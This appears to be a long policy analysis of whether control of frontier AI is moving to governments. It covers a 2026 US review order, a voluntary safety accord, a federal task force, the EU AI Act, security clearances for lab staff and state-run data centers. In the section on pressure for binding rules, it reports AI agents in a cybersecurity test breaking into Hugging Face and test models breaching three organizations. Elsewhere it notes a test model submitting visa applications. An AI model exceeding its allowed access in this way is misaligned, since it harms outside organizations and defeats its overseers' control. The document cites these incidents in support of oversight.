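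*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners," not from its public release. A lab that gave selected companies access a month before the public could therefore show the government its model two months before public release. Officials may also help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities, while the Commerce Department is only consulted. The order binds the agencies but not the labs, and says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

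The administration had finalized the detailed framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who argued that unclassified material need not be shared with everyone. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

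Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The order calls for limits on how agencies use the models, so holding a review copy would not amount to possession, even if those environments are on government machines.

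Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form instead of early versions, so a lab could use a new model internally for months before the government saw it. Open models are exempt, as they were under the Diffusion Rule.

### An accord and a task force

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to other computer systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent board committee would receive both sets of findings and make sure that managers fixed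 any problems.

The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord gives the state no enforceable right to be told about a model, to test it or to refuse it, though Trump has called the accord "morally binding."

Five days later Trump named the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*,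 2026).

The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. But that week its leaders had warned the labs that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, and Michael was to build a system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

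Officials met the six signatories on December 3, and the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

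Some of these promises might be legally enforceable indirectly. The FTC can sue companies for deceptive statements, so it could have a case against a lab that falsely told its customers it had hired an auditor. Its case would be much weaker against a lab that missed a target it had only said it aimed to meet.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar organization for stockbrokers. That organization can punish brokers effectively because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without such a law for AI labs, a lab that disliked a ruling could leave the organization.

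### European law and British testers

The European Commission has much of the legal authority that American officials lack. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the Commission when the compute used to train a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimated total for GPT-4. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts.

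If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Three percent of $14 billion, the annualized revenue figure Anthropic gave in February, would be $420 million.

The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, and it mainly applies to models that developers put on the European market. If a lab kept a model out of Europe, the Commission would struggle to compel the lab to share it. The spokesman who said that the new powers would secure access to Mythos was therefore probably too confident.

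Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, cannot compel a lab to submit a model, but its staff have been testing frontier models for years. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, looking at biological, cyber and software-development abilities. AISI also wrote Inspect, a free toolkit that other evaluators use to run such tests.

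With more than 100 technical staff, AISI may be the closest thing any democratic government has to in-house technical expertise on frontier models. Its staff know how to run models, build agents and find weaknesses in safeguards, skills that would help a state that obtained a model's weights. But they learn much less about how to train a frontier model, as do the agencies that buy them. Germany decided on June 8, 2026, to create its own AI Security Institute, according to LawAI (2026).

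| Arrangement | Right to be told | Right to test | Right to refuse release | Whether it binds the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | By agreement | By agreement | No | Only those that chose to sign |
| Order of June 2, 2026 | If the lab takes part | If the lab takes part | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | No, the labs hire the auditors | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Reporting system planned | No | No | No |
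| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No advance veto, but power to order withdrawal | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |

### Pressure for binding rules

The security incidents of summer 2026 made voluntary arrangements harder to defend. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Because these breaches happened during testing, a government review of nearly finished models might have missed them. They strengthen the case for incident reporting and embedded evaluators more than for a longer wait before release.

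The leading firms have themselves asked for binding rules, though they want different ones. OpenAI's June proposal would require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, but the developer would still decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks, such as those in California and New York, which would reduce its legal burden. The law Amodei asked for in November would go further by blocking some models.

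Several bills were already before Congress. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it.

The November elections improved the prospects for such bills, but Trump's opposition remains the main obstacle. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that a strong bill would struggle to survive Trump's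 opposition.

Congress can still do a lot without a standalone law. Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISI into a spending or defense bill that Trump would find hard to veto, and requiring lab staff to testify under oath about the models they are training. He also sees signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. The new Congress is therefore more likely to strengthen the government's rights to be informed and to test models than to let it block their release, unless another serious incident changes the president's mind or many Republican votes.

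### Whether review leads to control

The best evidence that review is a first stage of state control comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the model's June 26 launch at the government's request, and Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that, after the export directive against Anthropic two weeks before the launch, no lab could treat such a request as optional. The think tank often criticizes Trump. Its article and the October essay in Lawfare have the same author, so they are not independent sources.

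"Licensing system" is too strong a term for a 12-day delay to one model after a request. A licensing system would cover every qualifying model under known rules. The written measures have also become less strict. The administration dropped mandatory vetting, cut the 90-day window to 30 days, and responded to the summer's breaches with an accord under which the labs hire their own auditors. If officials had been steadily building state control, they would probably have used those breaches to demand more.

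The accord does not make the firms secure, because a lab that keeps every promise in it can still receive a letter from the Commerce Department. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but distinguishes a process with published thresholds and deadlines from one left to officials' discretion. She notes that export rules long set public limits on encryption strength while agencies kept their methods secret, and thinks AI review could work similarly.

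Discretion suits a president who wants influence over particular firms. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the framework is unpublished. The think tank proposes a law giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would make state control more durable but limit this president's discretion in using it.

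### Where this signpost stands

In the United States, testing by agreement is rated "routine" on the five-step scale, the highest rating it has reached. Refusal through review reached "used once" with GPT-5.6, if we count a request that a lab felt unable to decline, and is now rated "threatened." The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is rated "latent."

Routine testing is weak evidence of whether states will come to hold the capability, because governments would want to know about dangerous models whether or not they do. A federal law letting an agency block releases would be better evidence. If such a law had a 50 percent chance of passing by the end of 2028 with a shift to states and a 25 percent chance without one, its passage would raise the probability of a shift from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

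The labs' auditors are due by December 31, but they would not change the grade if the firms choose and pay them. The next event to watch is the end of the Force's 120-day window, around February 12, 2027. A recommendation that Congress give CAISI or the NSA a legal right to refuse a release would clearly break with the June order.

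## Security clearances and nationality rules for laboratory staff

If officials decided which researchers could train a model, they would have influence much earlier than government reviewers, who see the model only after it has been trained. They could also remove people the lab depends on. The American government has this power over people who design nuclear weapons, but not over people who train frontier models at private labs.

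### Clearances and citizenship rules

A personal security clearance is a federal agency's decision that a named person may see classified information. An employer or agency with classified work must sponsor the applicant, who fills in a long form about finances, relatives, foreign contacts and past conduct. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, then check the answers. The Energy Department grants its own clearances for nuclear secrets, and the highest is called Q. Clearance holders normally must be American citizens. They must report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, and protect the secrets for life.

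An agency can end a career by withdrawing a clearance. In 1953 the Navy revoked the clearance of William Greene, an engineer and executive at a military contractor. The company could not keep him, and he found no other work in aeronautics. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody had authorized officials to revoke clearances on the word of secret witnesses. Contractors' employees can now contest such a decision, but since a 1988 ruling the courts have rarely questioned an agency's judgment about whom to trust.

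The effect of losing a clearance depends on whether the job requires one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, received a Q clearance in 2019 for work with Los Alamos National Laboratory. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) reported in late November that he still had a clearance. Sources then told CNN that he had recently lost it, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's security clearance that helped him access US's nuclear secrets, revoked* (2026). He remained chief executive because the job does not require a clearance.

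The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants facility clearances, which allow companies to do classified work. A company with one must have cleared senior managers, appoint security officers, accept inspections and limit the influence of foreign owners. Other employees need personal clearances only if they handle classified information. A lab with a facility clearance can therefore employ foreign researchers on its main model. If it lost the clearance, it would lose its classified work but not its commercial business.

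A citizenship requirement excludes people by legal status, regardless of their conduct. It usually comes from a statute, a regulation or a government contract. A lab can't decide on its own to hire only citizens, because federal law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens unless the government requires it.

The relevant sign is a rule that people must hold a security clearance to work on training a lab's main frontier model. Clearances for engineers who serve defense customers do not count, because any defense contractor needs them, so they are almost equally likely with or without a shift to states.

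### What has happened since 2024

The labs' ties to the security services have grown. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. A year later the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels to advise the Army part-time. They included OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it said cleared engineers would support the work and cleared safety researchers would be involved.

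These ties give officials better contacts and the labs a better understanding of military needs, but they don't determine who may train a model. A director with a military past owes his duties to the company, and the Army did not gain authority over OpenAI's products by commissioning one of its executives.

The labs have also restricted their own staff. Citing the Financial Times, Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that by July 2025 OpenAI had installed fingerprint checks and limited how many employees could learn about sensitive projects, a practice it called "information tenting." Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. A company can relax such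 rules whenever it likes, so decisions about staff remain with the firm.

Officials have come closest to a general rule in private discussions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report in The Information that administration officials floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The June 5 directive to military and intelligence agencies instead offered willing companies help with vetting their staff.

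Government help with vetting could give the state influence over whom labs employ. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, requires employers who use certain outside background reports to tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and provide a copy on request. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the lab only a recommendation. A lab would find it hard to ignore a warning it couldn't examine, and if it always complied, officials would have an informal veto over its staff.

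Lawmakers have focused on the government's own laboratories. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the Energy Department to ban Chinese citizens from its national laboratories, partly to protect American leadership in AI, according to *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). By June two Republican senators had introduced the GATE Act, which would restrict access for nationals of adversary countries. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) cites department data showing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. Such a ban would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would limit whom the government could recruit if it trained a frontier model at a national laboratory.

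No published American law, regulation or order requires a clearance for frontier training at a private lab.

### The June directive reached Anthropic's own staff

The June 2026 export directive is the closest thing to a test of a nationality rule for laboratory staff, because it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (National Law Review, 2026). It applied to them whether or not a particular researcher was trustworthy.

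The directive fell far short of a clearance requirement. It named two finished models, and foreign employees could still have worked on training the next one, though without the company's best tools. Officials also let Anthropic keep those employees. A similar directive that named a model still in training would be much closer to the signpost, because it could remove researchers from the training run.

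A rule that covered only staff would be easier to enforce than the June directive was. Anthropic knows much more about its employees than about its users, since American employers must verify that the people they hire are allowed to work in the United States.

Export law already restricts who can do a few lab jobs. If a model explains to a foreign evaluator how to build a controlled weapon, the answer may count as an export even inside the United States. An employer can apply for a license for each person, but the government's policy is to refuse licenses to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects labs to keep some employees out of certain weapons evaluations, without barring them from the models altogether.

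### How many researchers a rule would remove

Labs do not publish the nationalities of their staff. A Just Security article cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it is not the share of foreign nationals. The article also cites MacroPolo, which tracks AI researchers and found that 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had undergraduate degrees from China. Those authors work all over the world, many at universities.

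Suppose a lab has 1,000 people working on frontier training, of whom 550 are citizens, 150 are permanent residents and 300 are on visas. These numbers are invented but consistent with the 70 percent estimate. Suppose also that a tenth of the citizens would refuse to apply for a clearance or fail to get one, and that research slows in proportion to the number of staff lost.

| Rule | Staff who could stay | Progress lost in a year |
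|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | None |
| Citizens and permanent residents only, as in export law | 700 | 3.6 months |
| Citizens only | 550 | 5.4 months |
| Clearance required | 495 | 6.1 months |

On these assumptions, a clearance requirement would erase a six-month lead over Chinese labs (the low end of Amodei's estimate) in about a year if those labs kept their present pace.

The loss from excluding foreign staff could be smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips, or if AI takes over more of their work. It could also be larger. Perhaps only a handful of people know how to keep a huge training run stable, and if several of them were on visas, the lab might have to delay the run. Some of those excluded would also join foreign competitors.

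Citizens would also have to wait for their background investigations. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is trying to speed these up with AI that makes small decisions for a human to review. Faster checks would shorten the wait but would not make any foreign researcher eligible.

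### Could the law make AI research secret?

Under the executive order that governs ordinary classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. This normally excludes a lab's privately funded research. But if a lab trains a model on classified data, the staff who handle the data need clearances. The Pentagon reportedly plans such training, which would create cleared teams, but they would adapt existing models rather than develop new ones.

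Nuclear law goes much further. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates it until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Access generally requires a clearance. The government interprets the law as covering even information that a private person develops from public sources.

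The courts have never settled whether Congress can go that far. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together without access to classified files. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the ban violated the First Amendment.

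The Atomic Energy Act could cover a model's answer that contained a bomb design, but not a new method for training models. Congress would have to write a new law for that, and it would be hard to draft because the basic methods of AI are public and foreign labs keep discovering more. A strict version would bar a Chinese researcher in California from sharing an idea about training with a colleague. A law limited to the weights and unpublished methods of the largest models would be more workable. It would also be the strongest form of this signpost, because it would probably come with a clearance requirement.

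Patent law already lets the government order some private inventors to keep their inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can issue such an order if a defense agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, most of them renewed from earlier years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device, but the government withdrew it within months, after public protest.

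Patent secrecy orders might occasionally block an AI paper, but they could not work as a clearance system. An order could apply to an AI invention only after the inventor had applied for a patent. Labs can keep a training method as a trade secret, and they do not normally patent weights. An order also limits who else can be told about an invention, so it would not remove researchers who already know it.

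### Theft and the loss of talent

The case for stricter vetting starts with espionage. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks that Chinese intelligence is very likely targeting the labs, and that the labs should be treated as strategic national assets but still operate like commercial companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, says in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy can learn a great deal from a lab's plans and partners without stealing a model.

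In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI (Forlini, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Daily Pakistan, *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail*, 2026). Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say that a foreign state was behind it (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*).

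The case does little to support a nationality rule modeled on export law. Mint reports that the suspect was a permanent resident, so such a rule would have let him stay. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him, but a specialist team found the recorder by searching the room. Clearances can fail too, as Edward Snowden had one when he copied the National Security Agency's files.

The senators who want to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories point out that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, so an honest researcher who passes every check might later give in to pressure. This is a better argument for a nationality rule, but the Chinese state can also threaten the relatives of someone who has become an American. Limits on who can copy model weights, and logs of what people ask unreleased models, protect against employees of any nationality who give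 in to such pressure.

Excluding researchers can also strengthen a rival country. The Federation of American Scientists warns that researchers who lose federal support on security grounds may look for it abroad. The most famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his clearance in 1950, left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program. The Chinese government now recruits AI researchers through programs such as Qiming, and has reportedly limited foreign travel by some of those already in China.

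Just Security proposes matching the checks to the damage each person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who run dangerous evaluations would answer questions about foreign ties, and the few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face something like a clearance investigation. In the hypothetical lab above, that might mean strict vetting for 50 people instead of 1,000. This seems the better approach, though it protects weights more reliably than ideas, which hundreds of researchers know.

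### Where this signpost stands

A requirement that staff hold security clearances to train frontier models is rated "latent" on the five-step scale and has never publicly risen above it. Even that rating is generous, because it assumes that an agency could refuse to buy a model unless cleared staff had trained it, and no published plan proposes this. Nationality limits on lab staff reached "used once" in June 2026 and are now rated "threatened." They came from the same letter as the controls on model access, so they should not count as separate evidence.

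A clearance requirement for laboratory staff would be fairly strong evidence that frontier AI capability is shifting to states. If a requirement had a 40 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2028 with such a shift and an 8 percent chance without one, its appearance would raise the probability of a shift from 10 percent to about 36 percent. The requirement would create a workforce that officials could move onto government machines much more quickly, though it would not give the government a model.

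The next event to watch is the Super Intelligence Force's report to the president, due in February 2027. Clayton has said that incident reporting is a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), and none of the committees that Asianet Newsable lists deals with vetting. More voluntary help with background checks would not change the grade, but a recommendation that Congress require clearances for people who train the largest models would raise it to "threatened."

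## Data centers that governments own or control

Researchers employed by the state could train a frontier model only if they had a large enough data center. Governments already own some of the world's best scientific supercomputers, and since 2025 the US Department of Energy has announced AI machines built with Nvidia, Oracle and AMD. How much computing capacity these machines give the state depends on who schedules the jobs that run on them.

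### Who picks the next job

Many projects share a large computer. Users submit jobs, and scheduling software queues them according to a set of rules. Whoever sets those rules and can clear the machine for an urgent job controls it, even if someone else owns the building or the chips.

| Arrangement | Example | Who decides which job runs next |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned and state-run | Alps, the Swiss public supercomputer that trained Apertus | Public employees |
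| State-owned and contractor-run | Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee | A contractor's staff, following the Energy Department's priorities |
| Privately owned on state land | A campus planned on federal land at Paducah, Kentucky | The company and its tenants |
| Privately owned with a reserved government share | Possibly Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago | The government for its share, the company for the rest |
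| Privately owned with a government customer | Oracle's cloud, which the Energy Department uses | The government, but only for the capacity it rents |

A government has nearly as much control over computers that a contractor runs for it as over computers it runs itself. A nonprofit company, UT-Battelle, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Energy Department. If the department replaced UT-Battelle, the computers would stay, and most of the staff would probably work for the new contractor.

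Reserving a share of a data center gives a government much less control than owning it. A government with half the hours on a machine can run its own jobs, but a training run would take twice as long unless the owner gave up the other half. A government that only rents chips has even less control, because it loses access to them when the contract ends.

### The Energy Department's new machines

The table shows four of the machines the department announced in October 2025. The power figure for Lux covers only the chips and uses AMD's rating of 1.4 kilowatts each. The figure for Equinox assumes the same power per chip as Solstice.

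| Machine | AI chips | Power | Who pays | Who may use it | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | About 4,000 AMD MI355X | About 6 MW | The department and AMD | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for AMD and paying partners | Running |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number unclear | Unclear | Public and private money | Scientists, from 2029 | Delivery due in 2028 |
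| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 20 MW | Public and private money, split unclear | Scientists, other terms unclear | No public sign that it is running |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 200 MW | Probably private investors for the most part | Scientists, and perhaps firms that reserve capacity | Planned |

Lux opened to scientists on November 16, 2026, about a year after the announcement. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the part of the laboratory that operates Lux for the department, offers half of Lux's 3.5 million yearly node-hours to paying users (a node is a server with eight of the AI chips). AMD uses some of that half to develop and test its own products and finds partners for some of the rest. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously, so small research groups could hardly afford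 it.

Lux is therefore a mixed case. The laboratory runs the job queue, so its staff could clear the machine for a government job immediately, though the Department of Energy might then owe compensation to AMD and the other partners. The department says public and private investment in Lux and Discovery totals more than $1 billion, but it doesn't give a breakdown that would show whether AMD paid for its half of the hours.

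Using all its chips at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, Lux could repeat the training of Apertus in about 18 days, but it would need almost four years for a run the size of the largest published estimate for 2025.

Solstice would matter far more because it would have 100,000 Blackwell chips, the same as the hypothetical government machine described earlier, which could complete that run in about 64 days. The Department of Energy promises in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) that scientists will use Solstice and Equinox to train "new frontier models" for open science. But Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, could not tell from the announcements who was paying for Solstice or where it would go.

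Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. In early July, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page still described Equinox and Solstice as in early stages of development.

Later that month, Argonne asked companies and universities how to build, finance and use a center with 100,000 chips. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, names Nvidia as the anchor partner. The size, place and supplier match Solstice, so this is probably the same project. Argonne wants private investors to put in at least $6 billion during the first 18 months, and it invited outside organizations to reserve capacity (Washington Technology, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*, 2026). The department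 could therefore end up with a share in a private data center, though the machine was announced as the department's largest.

### Private campuses on federal land

The largest projects on federal land are private. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers with their own power supply: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

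The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026) gives the cost as $100 billion, about 70 percent of it for chips and other equipment. The utility company NextEra will build and own 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. Brookfield was still talking to possible commercial tenants in the summer of 2026. The Energy Department expects construction to finish in 2031. It announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March.

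The Savannah River project is at an earlier stage. On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center (NNSA, 2026).

RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* counts 12 sites on military land that the Pentagon has offered to developers. Nearly all the military and Energy Department sites it examined would need major new power supplies to run a gigawatt data center. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a defense spending bill that would require scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026).

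When a government owns the land under a data center, its control over the chips depends on the lease. A lease could reserve part of the capacity for public use, let officials approve the tenants, or give the government priority in an emergency. It could also let the government take over the operation if the developer went bankrupt, or keep the equipment when the lease ended. The announcements for Paducah and Savannah River mention none of these rights. The Department of Energy was still negotiating the Savannah River lease, so it could ask for them.

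The main statute on leasing military land gives the Pentagon somewhat more power. It lets the military revoke a lease at any time, unless the relevant service secretary finds that waiving this right would promote national defense or the public interest. A developer borrowing billions of dollars would almost certainly ask for that waiver. Even without a waiver, revocation would only evict the tenant, who could normally take the chips away. To keep them, the government would need the same requisition authority that it lacks elsewhere.

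### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource is a small public network that gives researchers time on AI supercomputers. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI, opened fully in Bristol in July 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The government paid for it and the University of Bristol runs it, much as contractors run the American laboratories. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the network's capacity twentyfold by 2030. If Isambard-AI were the baseline, the expanded network would equal roughly 110,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

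The European Union already has a larger public machine, JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich. It has about 24,000 chips similar to Isambard-AI's and ranks fifth on the Top500. The EU is also adding smaller "AI factories", which offer computing time and help to researchers and companies. One of these, HammerHAI in Stuttgart, will have a €55 million system paid for with European, German and state funds, according to HPE, which is building it.

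The much larger "gigafactories" are still planned, with none publicly known to be operating as of late November 2026. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund of public and private money for four of them, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. Each would have around 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as JUPITER. But private investors would expect to use or sell much of the capacity, so officials might control only a share of it.

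### The largest machines in megawatts

Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Aurora, at Argonne, draws the most power of the American government's publicly known supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the fastest of them on the Top500 and second in the world to LineShine, a Chinese government supercomputer.

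| Machine | Power | Colossus 2's power as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, running | 946 MW | 1 |
| Aurora, running | 39 MW | 24 |
| El Capitan, running | 30 MW | 32 |
| Solstice, planned | 200 MW | 4.7 |

The figures for Aurora and El Capitan are benchmark measurements, while those for Colossus 2 and Solstice describe site capacity, so they are not exactly comparable. Solstice should also be compared with the largest private machine at the time it opens.

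Power is also an imperfect measure of AI computing because chips differ. Lux has newer chips than Frontier and reaches about 70 percent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, although Frontier has more than nine times as many chips. Solstice's 200 megawatts for 100,000 Blackwell chips works out to 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a site like Colossus 2 could hold about 473,000 of them, which would give it 32 times El Capitan's power but only about 24 times its peak 16-bit speed.

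A classified government machine could be larger than any in the table. But one the size of Colossus 2 would be very hard to hide, because it would need as much electricity as about 700,000 homes, according to a rule of thumb the Associated Press uses. One the size of El Capitan would be much easier to hide.

SpaceXAI has to serve customers as well as train models. If it kept half of Colossus 2 for training, that half would still draw 12 times as much power as Aurora, whose time is also divided among many scientific projects.

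Despite the gap, the government has enough chips for a run that counts as frontier-scale under the one-tenth rule. At 40 percent utilization, El Capitan could do a tenth of the largest published run of 2025 in about 33 days. The National Nuclear Security Administration would have to interrupt its weapons simulations for that month, and experiments would take more time. The largest runs of 2026 may also have raised the threshold. But the government controls El Capitan's queue and would not need any lab's permission to use it.

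### Public capacity or a private subsidy

The Energy Department presents its partnerships as a quick way to build public capacity with private money. The Lux cluster at Oak Ridge is good evidence for this. It was running within about 13 months, public projects get half its time, and the laboratory's staff are learning to run a modern AI cluster. If AMD withdrew, they could probably keep the machine going for some time, but would eventually need spare parts and software updates.

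The opposing view is that these projects mainly help firms build faster. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) relays a press report that officials are using federal land partly to overcome local opposition to data centers. That help is valuable to a developer even if it pays a fair rent. At Paducah the firms would get the land and a powerful ally in the government, and no announced term gives the government any computing time. The claim that firms also get public power is weaker there, because NextEra will build its own plant and state regulators must approve the power agreement.

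Such a project can benefit the public in other ways, such as by creating jobs and reusing an industrial site, but these benefits do not help a government train a model. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah, a site whose cleanup may last until 2065. If Paducah and Savannah River are both built as planned, they will add 2.8 gigawatts of private computing capacity, 14 times the power of Solstice.

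The government's free share of Solstice could be large or small, but the project's finances suggest that a large one is unlikely. Suppose that all 100,000 chips and their building cost $6 billion, and that investors want that money back in five years. The chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, so investors would need to charge about $1.37 an hour if they sold every hour. If scientists got half the time free, the price of the rest would have to double to about $2.74, before electricity, staff or profit. That is close to the illustrative market rent of $3 used earlier, so the department would probably have to pay for its share or accept a much smaller one.

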